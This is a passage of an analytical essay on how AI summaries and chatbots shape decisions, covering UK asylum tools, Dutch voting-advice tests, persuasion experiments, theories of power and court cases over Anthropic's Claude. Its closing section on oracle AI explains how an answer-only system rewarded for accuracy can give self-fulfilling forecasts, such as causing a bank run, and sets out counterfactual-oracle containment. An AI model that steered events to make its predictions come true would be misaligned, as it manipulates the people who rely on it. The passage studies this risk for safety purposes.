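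In the department's latest reply, in October 2026, a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that AI only helps them find their way around interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. The same report, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, says that the independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. In 2025, the inspector found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

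How far caseworkers check the summaries also depends on their working conditions. According to Electronic Immigration Network, an earlier inspection found that decision-makers who left had typically stayed only about 11 months, and recommended that the Home Office make quality a core objective again alongside productivity. In Aghion and Tirole's model, inexperience and pressure for output both make an official less likely to learn enough to overrule an adviser. There is also no clear sign of the promised productivity gains. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing or policy changes could explain the drop, so it does not show that the tools slowed caseworkers down.

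### How a missing sentence can become a finding

Many asylum claims depend on whether the official believes the claimant. Suppose a woman says early in her interview that the police arrested her in March. Forty questions later, she says they arrested her after a demonstration in May. Near the end, she explains that the police arrested her twice, and that she had not thought the first arrest worth mentioning again because they let her go within an hour.

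According to the summary, the applicant first gave March as the date of her arrest and later gave May. She did give both dates, but the summary leaves out the explanation for the difference. The caseworker reads the summary first, as its designers intended, and sees what looks like one arrest with two dates. When she turns to the transcript, she confirms that the summary reported both dates correctly and reads the remaining pages quickly.

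She now doubts that any arrest took place, so she asks the other tool about the risk to people who have attended demonstrations, rather than to people whom the police have arrested twice. It answers, accurately, that ordinary demonstrators face little risk. In her refusal letter, she writes that the claimant's account of her arrest is inconsistent, and that even if the claimant did attend a demonstration, she would be safe at home.

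The summary tool left out one sentence. The caseworker took every later step herself, and each was reasonable given the one before. A manager checking the file would find that the caseworker had opened every document, and she could truthfully say that the AI had not made the decision.

This mistake has a good chance of coming to light, because the letter mentions the dates and a lawyer can find the explanation in the transcript. Suppose the woman had also said that her brother had joined a banned party. If the summary omits this and the caseworker overlooks it, the letter will probably not mention the brother, so it will contain no false statement about him for a lawyer to correct. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this would be a nondecision, because nobody considered the risk from her brother's politics.

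The example is invented, and nobody has published figures on how often this happens. The Home Office reported that no decision in the pilot fell short of its standard for reasons connected with the summary tool. But it had removed the incomplete summaries its specialists found, which are the most likely to cause such a mistake.

### Do accurate summaries change decisions?

Experiments in other fields give some idea of the risk. In the one closest to the arrest example, *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) took 300 management reports and 297 transcripts of investor calls from America's 100 or so largest listed companies. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, cut each document to about 4 per cent of its length, which would turn a 50-page interview into two pages. Two other models then read either the full document or the summary and judged whether the company's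 prospects were good, neutral or bad.

| | Management reports | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment changed on rereading the full document | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Judgment changed on reading the summary instead | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| The same, when the prompt asked for caveats and comparisons to be kept | 21.2% | 22.1% |

The first row controls for randomness, because a model sometimes gives a different answer when it rereads the same text. The summaries changed the judgment about four times as often as rereading did.

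Lee and colleagues also found that caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the management reports but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. The summaries kept the headline results but dropped the sentences that explained how to interpret them, much as the two dates survived in the asylum example. To test whether this mattered, they took the summaries that had changed a judgment and put the missing qualifications back. That restored the original judgment in 37 per cent of cases, against 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Missing context therefore seems to be an important part of the problem, though far from all of it.

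Models also distorted the judgments in different directions, some towards optimism and others towards pessimism. When Lee and colleagues compared four models' summaries of the same documents, two summaries led to the same judgment only about 75 per cent of the time. This comes close to a test of framing power in which only the selection of information varies, which the child-protection trials could not provide. However, some summaries may have contained errors, and rereading alone changes a few judgments.

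The largest limitation is that models made all the judgments. A professional investor might notice that a summary had suspiciously few caveats, and a caseworker has a duty to read the original. A changed judgment also isn't always worse. In a commercial forecasting product, predictions of share returns were 8.3 per cent better, by the researchers' measure of accuracy, when they were based on summaries that a second process had checked against the source rather than on the full documents. Predictions based on ordinary summaries were worse than those based on the full documents. A good summary can evidently help by removing distractions.

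There is some evidence about human readers, but it comes from older and mostly small models. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested models including GPT-3.5-turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3, and found that summaries changed the overall tone of the original in 26.42 per cent of cases. They then asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for readers of the originals.

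That gap of 32 percentage points overstates the usual effect, because the researchers deliberately chose examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found complete reversals in at most 4 per cent of any model's summaries of reviews. Most changes were to or from neutral.

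Some of those changes may not be distortions. In one example, a buyer praises a tablet computer at length, complains about its storage and then says he is returning it. Another model classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary seems fair, since the buyer is returning the tablet.

A better prompt may not solve the problem. The earlier version measured how often summaries drew much more heavily on the beginning of a text than on the middle. When the researchers told one Llama model not to omit any part of the text or alter its tone, the share of its summaries of reviews that did this rose from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent, and changes of tone became slightly more common. Lee and colleagues had better results from a newer model, so this may be partly a weakness of small, old models.

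Summaries of several sources can also lose the disagreement between them. According to Lee and colleagues, *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, a 2026 paper by Favour Aghaebe and colleagues, finds that language models may quietly resolve a dispute between sources and so suppress the minority view. This matters more for the policy search tool than for the interview summaries. If four reports say that the police in a country protect a religious minority, and a fifth says that they do not in one province, "the police generally provide protection" is a fair summary of the five, but it leaves out the fifth report's finding, which may be the only one that matters for a claimant from that province.

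### Are human summaries any better?

People also leave things out. A tired caseworker making notes on her third interview of the day will omit some facts, and a junior official may omit those the minister would prefer not to read. It is therefore unfair to compare an AI summary with a perfect reading of the file, at least where nobody would have read the file perfectly.

The experiments described so far don't compare AI summaries with summaries written by a human colleague, which would be a fairer test. Lee and colleagues compared AI summaries with full documents, and Alessa and colleagues compared them with original reviews. The Home Office compared caseworkers who had an AI summary with caseworkers who had none, which is sensible for deciding whether to introduce the tool but doesn't show whether a colleague's summary would have omitted more or less.

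A 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee did compare AI and human summaries, in this case of scientific research. It found that the odds of a sweeping generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, which often dropped details that limited a finding, such as whom it applied to. The models are again out of date, and summarising a medical trial is a different task from summarising an interview about persecution. But the missing material was of the same kind as in the financial study.

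Even if AI and human summaries omitted facts equally often, their omissions would probably follow different patterns. Officials have different habits, so one will often notice a type of fact that another tends to overlook. A department that uses one model and one prompt may lose the same type of fact from thousands of files. A shared fault is easier to correct once somebody has found it, because changing the prompt changes every later summary. But it is also harder for caseworkers to notice, since none of them has a colleague whose summaries look different.

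### Briefings for ministers and legislators

The public knows more about the Home Office tools than about most tools of this kind. Other public bodies, including the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate, have put their summarising tools on the government's register, according to Illingworth. The register lists systems that a department has adopted, so it is much less likely to include cases where a civil servant gives a long report to a general chatbot and uses the result in a briefing.

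The Ministry of Defence does not keep central records of AI use in policy documents, and it leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. Thomas (2026) reported this in November 2026 in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on the ministry's answer to a freedom of information request. Even if staff check carefully, a minister could not look up which of last year's policy papers relied on an AI summary, and neither could anyone investigating a bad decision.

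The Telegraph analysed 260 British government documents and found up to 85 per cent AI text, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026). Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. It would also miss the case that matters most here, in which an official writes a briefing in her own words using facts selected by an AI summary.

The most direct evidence about parliaments comes from a small test in Romania. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed changes to the law and asked them to write the most likely official justification for each. Another model scored the results against the real memoranda from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Newer models have since replaced all six.

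The models did well on routine bills, such as those putting European Union directives into national law. On politically unusual proposals, they produced reasons that sounded plausible but had no basis in the real memorandum. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to identify the right kinds of argument but supported them with wrong details, including invented article numbers. Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of the local context is a greater risk to legislators than a steady political bias. The study covered only 15 bills and used no human judges, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding. A legislator could also avoid much of the problem by giving the model the real memorandum.

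The scoring has a more basic weakness as a test of advice. An official memorandum argues for a bill, and its writers have good reason to leave out the best arguments against it. A model that reproduced the memorandum perfectly would score 5 out of 5, but a legislator who relied on it might not learn who stands to lose from the bill.

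## How much do chatbots shape what voters and users consider?

A legislator who doubts an AI's account of a bill can read the official memorandum, but a voter who asks a chatbot which party to support has no such document to check. Hardly anyone will read 15 manifestos to find out whether the answer left out the party that suits them best.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

In October 2025, shortly before the parliamentary election on the 29th, the Dutch data protection authority tested how chatbots respond to requests for voting advice. Fifteen parties held seats in the outgoing parliament. The authority made up profiles of typical voters for each party, 200 per party according to Euronews (2025), and asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) for voting advice based on them. It also compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting guides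 that ask users for their views on a list of political statements and show which parties' positions come closest.

Either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often. Four other parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, almost never did, even when the voter profile exactly matched their views.

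Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56 per cent with the two parties' expected election result. A better comparison is with the share that accurate matching would have produced. The test used the same number of made-up voters for every party, so a chatbot that matched each voter to the right party would have put these two first in two cases out of 15, or about 13 per cent. The actual 56 per cent was more than four times as high.

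Party size alone doesn't explain the chatbots' recommendations. GroenLinks-PvdA had won 25 seats in the previous election and the VVD 24, yet the chatbots seldom put the VVD first. One possible explanation is that they sorted each voter into left or right and then named the most prominent party on that side, but the results don't establish this.

The headline figures count only the party each chatbot ranked first. A chatbot that ranked the PVV first and the CDA second would still have shown the voter the CDA. The test is therefore better evidence of how chatbots order the parties they show than of which parties they leave out.

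### Is a voting guide a fair yardstick?

The editors of the voting guides StemWijzer and Kieskompas also have framing power, because they choose the statements. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on housing and climate, and with another on tax, crime and migration. Her best match depends on how many statements the guide includes on each subject. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2009) simulated many versions of a Belgian guide with different sets of statements. They found that the selection considerably affected which parties the guide recommended.

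Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the guides' method as balanced, transparent and verifiable. Transparency and verifiability are easier to defend than balance, because anyone can read the statements and check the position a guide gives each party, but no list of statements is balanced for every voter.

This is a good reason not to treat a guide's top result as the correct vote, but it does little to justify the chatbots' answers. When a made-up voter's opinions exactly match the CDA's, the prompt already determines which subjects count. The chatbots only had to recognise the match, yet they almost never put the CDA first.

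The profiles are a more serious limitation, because few real users type in a full set of political opinions. They might mention rents and a hospital closure, and the chatbot then has to decide what else matters or ask them. If it asks, it can also steer them by how it groups the parties, like the restaurant assistant. The test doesn't show whether advice is more or less skewed in such conversations.

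### From skewed advice to votes

D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the election with 26 seats. The PVV also took 26, down from 37, but finished about 30,000 votes behind. GroenLinks-PvdA fell from 25 seats to 20. Neither of the two parties the chatbots favoured won, but the chatbots' advice may still have had an effect, because both parties might have done worse without it.

How large the effect could be depends on how many people asked chatbots for advice. Before the election, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) reported a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens about how likely they were to ask an AI chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten per cent said they were likely to, and 13 per cent said they might.

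| Age | Likely to ask | Might ask | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

De León and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 1.8 million citizens, which is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of eligible voters would be about 1.3 million. The survey also measured intentions. Some people who said they were likely to ask will have forgotten to, and others may have been too embarrassed to say they would.

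Even a small effect could matter in a close election. About 10.5 million people voted. If a tenth had asked a chatbot, and a tenth of those had switched party because of the answer, about 105,000 votes would have moved, more than three times D66's lead over the PVV. But the switching rate is invented, since nobody measured how many people followed the advice. Some switches would also have cancelled out, because the chatbots favoured parties on opposite sides.

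British figures suggest similar levels of use. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In a 2026 poll reported in *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026), 13 per cent of the British public said they talked to chatbots to form their political opinions. The public relations firm behind the poll also analyses how chatbots answer questions, so it has some interest in the subject seeming important. Both surveys asked about much broader uses than asking a chatbot how to vote.

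### Local parties in the 2026 elections

The authority ran another test before the Dutch municipal elections of 18 March 2026, this time with five chatbots, including Claude. Less than 1 per cent of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*. Beeble is a software company's blog, so the exact figure may not be reliable, but NL Times' *voting aid* page also reports the regulator's warning that chatbots ignore local parties.

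This result is closer to pure omission than the first test's. Local parties, which stand in only one municipality, won about a third of the vote in the 2022 municipal elections, so chatbots that almost never name one leave a large part of the ballot out of the lists they give voters. The omission is probably an unintended result of the training data. A party that exists in one town has a few web pages and perhaps some coverage in a local newspaper, while the national parties appear all over the data.

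Local media reported that some AI-made voting guides, for places such as Gouda and Leiden, made the opposite mistake and recommended parties that did not exist (Bikker and Heerma 2026, in the parliamentary record *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). One of these guides, keus.nl, was based on Claude, and its maker took it offline. Pieter Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against such guides. Voters can spot an invented party more easily than a missing one, because they will look for it on the ballot paper and not find it.

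After the first test, the authority called on chatbot companies to stop people using their systems for voting advice. Heerma (2026) wrote in *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, a letter to parliament, that officials then spoke to Anthropic and OpenAI about reliable election information. The letter does not mention any change by either company. In July the ministry wrote in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that voters had been using AI voting aids more often. Its only source was the authority's 2025 press release, which makes the same claim without a figure.

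Chatbots sometimes refuse to recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, which it initially declined to say. The newspaper explains that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases. Refusing to recommend a candidate removes the crudest kind of steering, but the chatbot keeps most of its power to frame the choice. If a voter asks what each candidate thinks about housing, for example, the chatbot must choose which candidates to describe and which of their policies to mention.

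### Experiments on political persuasion

The Dutch tests measured what chatbots say, not what people do afterwards. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured the effect on people, but they tested a different kind of chatbot.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to change participants' minds. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In the most persuasive set-up, the estimated shift was about 16 points, and 26 among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

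Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between versions, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

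In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

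The models in both studies are old, and newer ones might well be more persuasive. But the participants had agreed to take part and sat through a political conversation, which most people avoid. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them, and concluded that campaigns can still reach large numbers of voters much more easily by traditional methods. This is reassuring about parties that use chatbots to canvass, but less so about people who open ChatGPT and ask, because nobody has to win their attention.

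The greater difficulty is that the chatbots in the persuasion experiments openly argued for one side because they were instructed to, while those in the Dutch test had no such instruction. The experiments show that a chatbot can change people's minds when someone tells it to, and the Dutch test shows that ordinary chatbots give skewed advice. Multiplying the two results would not give the effect of ordinary chatbots on an election.

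### Persuasion by argument and influence by omission

An advocate also leaves out facts. A chatbot that argues for Harris with twenty facts has presumably picked twenty that favour her, much as Milgrom's salesman reports only the data that help him sell. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the facts that participants did not see. A researcher could test how much by comparing the effect of twenty facts that favour Harris with the effect of twenty split evenly between the candidates. Neither Hackenburg's team nor Lin's made that comparison, so their results are evidence about persuasion by argument, but an unknown part of the effect may come from omission.

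Experiments that change only which options or considerations an assistant mentions appear to be rare. Some older and smaller studies come close.

The cleanest evidence concerns the order in which information appears. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first. This change in order alone raised the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20 per cent or more. A chatbot's answer usually contains far fewer items than a page of search results, so the choice of what to include matters more, although users can ask for other items.

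Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favoring one side. Their texts leaned the same way, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. The assistant made one set of considerations easier to think of than another, without debating anyone. This is close to framing power, though the writers may also have come to agree with sentences because they had just presented them as their own.

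A third experiment resembles the depot vote. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked about 300 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money among four public services after discussing it with a chatbot. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative slant without telling the participants. People's budgets moved in the direction of the slant, even when their own party leaned the other way. But the slant could affect everything the chatbot said, including its arguments, tone and choice of facts, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of omission.

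Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing two groups of undecided voters the same description of the parties, but with one suitable party deleted from one group's version. They could then ask both groups which parties they had considered and whether they had looked anywhere else. Judging how much influence is acceptable would still require a separate benchmark.

Such a test would probably find large effects for some parties and none for others. An omission can only hide a party from people who don't already have it in mind, so it should do most harm to new, small and local parties. Someone who has voted CDA for forty years will still think of it if a chatbot leaves it out. Persuasion can affect well-known parties too, because a good argument can turn people against a party they know well.

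### Do chatbots widen the choice?

The comparison so far has been with a complete and fair list of parties, which many voters never see. In *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*, Carmiggelt and van de Koppel (2026) surveyed 3,963 eligible Dutch voters for the interior ministry after the March 2026 municipal elections. In the weeks before the vote, 19 per cent had seen no online voting guides, manifestos, other information from parties or broadcast debates, up from 10 per cent before the parliamentary election. Among people who did not vote, the figure was 33 per cent.

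For someone in that position, a chatbot that names four parties could be an improvement. She can ask what a municipal council does, get an answer in plain language and ask follow-up questions without feeling foolish. Only 51 people found manifestos hard to understand, but half of them blamed the amount of information, and a short answer solves that problem. Even the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that chatbots can make election information more accessible.

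Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who researched political issues either by talking to a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. This held across several models and instructions. It is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave voters misinformed. It doesn't show that they present a fuller range of options, because a person can learn several true things about three parties without hearing of a fourth.

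The evidence is less encouraging on the range of information users consider. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Nikhil Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared people who researched a disputed topic through an AI chat with people who used ordinary web search. The chat users asked more one-sided questions, so part of the narrowing came from the users themselves. A chatbot that shared their opinion made the bias stronger. Even if a chatbot treats every party fairly, it will leave out whatever the user did not think to ask about if it only answers the question asked.

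Chatbots also seem unlikely to reach mainly people who would otherwise consult nothing. People aged 18 to 34 are the most willing to ask AI for voting advice, and Carmiggelt and van de Koppel found that this group already used online voting guides the most, at 57 per cent against 44 per cent overall. It was also less likely than most to have seen no information. Many of these voters may replace a guide with a chatbot, or use both and notice when the two disagree. Figures for whole age groups cannot show whether this happens, because the young people who ask chatbots may be the ones who skip the guides. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same people about both, and the 2026 survey did not include chatbots in its list of sources.

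## Whose power is it if the system has no aims of its own?

The chatbots in the 2026 Dutch test almost never recommended a local party, though probably nobody at the companies behind them wanted local parties to lose. If the omission lost those parties votes, the power over that result might have belonged to the developer that trained the model, another company or a public body that may have written its standing instructions and designed the page that displays its answers, the voter or official who relied on the answer, or the system that produced it. Perhaps nobody had that power, just as nobody has power over a drought.

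### Who could have acted otherwise?

Lukes's theory offers a way to choose between them. He thinks people ask who has power largely to find out who is responsible for what happened, so a holder of power must be someone who could have acted otherwise. The holder need not have intended the outcome. In one of his examples, a drug company sells a dangerous drug without knowing the danger. The company exercised power over the people who took the drug if it could have found out, but Lukes sees little point in calling it power if the knowledge did not exist at the time.

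In the depot case, the answer depends on why the page left out the rainwater.

| Reason for the omission | Who could have prevented it | What they would have had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The training data seldom mentions drainage | The developer | That the model tends to leave drainage out of planning advice |
| The council's template has only four headings | Whoever wrote the template | That building on a hill affects the streets below |
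| The councillor asked only about money and homes | The councillor | That the cellars on Mill Lane flood |
| The model mentions drainage in some answers but not in others | Anyone who asked it twice | That its answers vary |

The template's author has the weakest excuse, because anyone who plans buildings knows that rain runs downhill. The developer has probably never heard of Mill Lane, but it could have asked the model about a few hundred building plans and counted how often drainage came up, so its ignorance is like that of a drug company that skipped a trial. Random variation comes closest to being nobody's power, because no one chose whether the answer would mention drainage, but someone still decided that the council would see only one answer.

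Several of these reasons can apply at once. Each person can then truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the omission, but that doesn't excuse any of them. A fifth heading or a question from the councillor would have put drainage on the page, whatever the training data contained.

Their power differs more in its reach. A template affects one council, while a gap in a model affects every council that uses it. In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosopher's account of power and AI, Lazar (2024) calls this reach "concentration". He distinguishes it from how strongly power affects a person and how much of that person's life it covers. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The head of the company that makes it can influence bail decisions in many places at once by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Lazar argues that no individual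 could previously do that without going through legislatures or courts.

### Tool or actor?

Lazar's "automatic authorities" are automated systems through which someone exercises power by largely determining what people may know and have, and what their options are. If such a system only applies rules that people wrote, he regards it as a tool, and the power belongs to the people who installed it. VioGén is a clear case, since Spanish officials chose its questions and weights.

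Lazar thinks other systems may hold power themselves. Roughly, a system very likely does if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases.

The condition about control is the doubtful one. No developer approves each of its chatbot's answers, but developers can change a general pattern once they know about it, as they did when they trained chatbots to avoid recommending candidates. Framing power, as defined here, depends more on such patterns than on any single answer. Developers therefore have effective control over the omissions they look for, but nobody has effective control over the rest. When nobody has looked for an omission, the power is the system's under Lazar's conditions but the developer's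 under Lukes's, provided that a reasonable test would have found the omission. Lukes's answer is more useful because it identifies someone who ought to run the test.

Some writers reject the idea that a system could hold power. In *AI is not an agent*, an opinion piece for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, and that machines can do none of these things. She objects to describing AI as a competitor or a collaborator, and warns that such language takes agency from ordinary people and gives it to machines, or in reality to those who design and control them. She thinks AI should be a tool that people keep firmly under their control.

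This is a sound goal, but it doesn't describe how people use many advisory systems. The depot system, unlike a spreadsheet, chose which costs to include, and the councillors who used it could not see how. Margaryan's claim about forethought has also become harder to defend as AI systems have started to plan and carry out long tasks on their own, though her warning about designers holds whether or not that claim is true.

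*The Digital Gorilla* takes the opposite position, that some AI systems are a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. It presents this as a claim about how they function, not what they are, and compares them with companies, which the law treats as actors although they are not human. It also argues that regulators keep classifying AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and so often notice its power only after the important design choices have taken effect.

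The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness shows that the complaint is fair, but the comparison with companies is weaker. A court can fine a company and shareholders can replace its directors, but there is no equivalent way to hold a language model to account. *The Digital Gorilla* cites Lukes when it describes AI systems as wielding power in their own right, but he is an awkward source for that claim because he ties power to responsibility.

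Margaryan denies that AI has intentions, and *The Digital Gorilla* does not claim that it does, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ mainly on where to look when something goes wrong. Calling the system an actor draws attention to effects that nobody planned, but it also lets an official blame the system. For a missing rainwater estimate, it is better to start with the people listed in the table.

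### What the supplier controls

In 2026 two American courts had to decide how much influence a developer has over a model it has already delivered. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, wanted the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems.

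The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, reasoning that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

The judges disagreed about whether a company's motive matters. The law covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful arrangement or control, whether for good reasons or bad. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was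 concerned with people who subvert a system by deception. CCIA warns that, on the majority's reading, openly agreed contract terms could make any supplier a security risk.

Whichever reading is right as law, the majority's better describes how framing power works, because a developer can determine what a model leaves out without meaning any harm. Henderson's concern with deception makes more sense for deciding whether to punish the developer.

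The federal court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result a month earlier, in a parallel case under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. It also found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the department has installed it, cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means, and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

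The courts' factual findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A supplier has most of its influence during training, so it can shape what a model tends to mention even if it never changes the model again. If Claude is like other black boxes in this respect, the suppliers of competing models have the same influence.

Both cases were about uses that a supplier forbids, not about what a model omits. Users can notice a refusal more easily than an omission. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's requests, Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. If the model had answered every request but left out one relevant risk each time, the agency might never have complained.

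Governments outside the United States have a further difficulty if they rely on American models, because the American government can cut off access. In June 2026 it ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's newest models, which raised concerns about Britain's reliance on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for AI technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Computer Weekly reported in November that ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, run on American companies' models.

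The American government could use such an order to force a British department to change models at short notice, but not to edit the department's briefing. Switching models might well change the briefing, since two models' summaries of the same document can lead to different judgments. The department would still write the prompts, choose what to display and decide whether to compare several models, and it would remain responsible for those choices despite depending on a foreign supplier.

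### Systems that only answer questions

Some AI safety researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing the system's aims. An oracle AI is a purely advisory system that can only answer questions. The idea began as a way to contain an AI that might be dangerous if it could act. But answers also affect the world, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy during training can end up giving self-fulfilling answers.

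Suppose an oracle earns a point for each correct forecast, and someone asks it whether a small savings bank will fail this month. The chance of failure is 10 per cent if the oracle makes no forecast or forecasts that the bank will survive. If it forecasts failure, savers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98 per cent.

| Forecast | Chance of being right if people read it | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
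|---|---|---|
| The bank survives | 90% | 90% |
| The bank fails | 98% | 10% |

The oracle gets its highest score by forecasting that the bank will fail, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. It doesn't need any preference about what happens to the bank. This incentive exists only if training scores the oracle on forecasts that people have read, because a model that learns purely from records of past events cannot improve its score by influencing them.

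Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody has seen yet.
2. A random draw decides whether people will see it. Suppose the draw hides one answer in 20.
3. If the draw hides the answer, software keeps it from everyone until the facts are known. The software then scores the answer, and the oracle receives its reward.
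4. If the draw does not hide the answer, people read it and use it as they like. The oracle receives no reward, however accurate the answer turns out to be.

The expected reward is therefore the chance that the draw hides the answer, multiplied by the chance that the answer is right if nobody reads it. Forecasting survival earns 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 points on average, and forecasting failure earns 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The oracle cannot predict which answers will count, so it does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer. People can use the other 19 in 20 answers, and their reactions don't affect the oracle's reward.

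With this design, people lose some of the answers, the scoring must be secure, and the facts must eventually come out without the oracle's help. The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. That often suits warnings, since a council can learn what to prevent from a forecast that the cellars will flood next winter. It is less suitable for comparing plans. If the draw hides the oracle's page about the depot and the council builds Plan One anyway, nobody will ever learn how much revenue Plan Two would have brought in. The oracle therefore has little incentive to forecast accurately for a plan that it predicts the council will reject.

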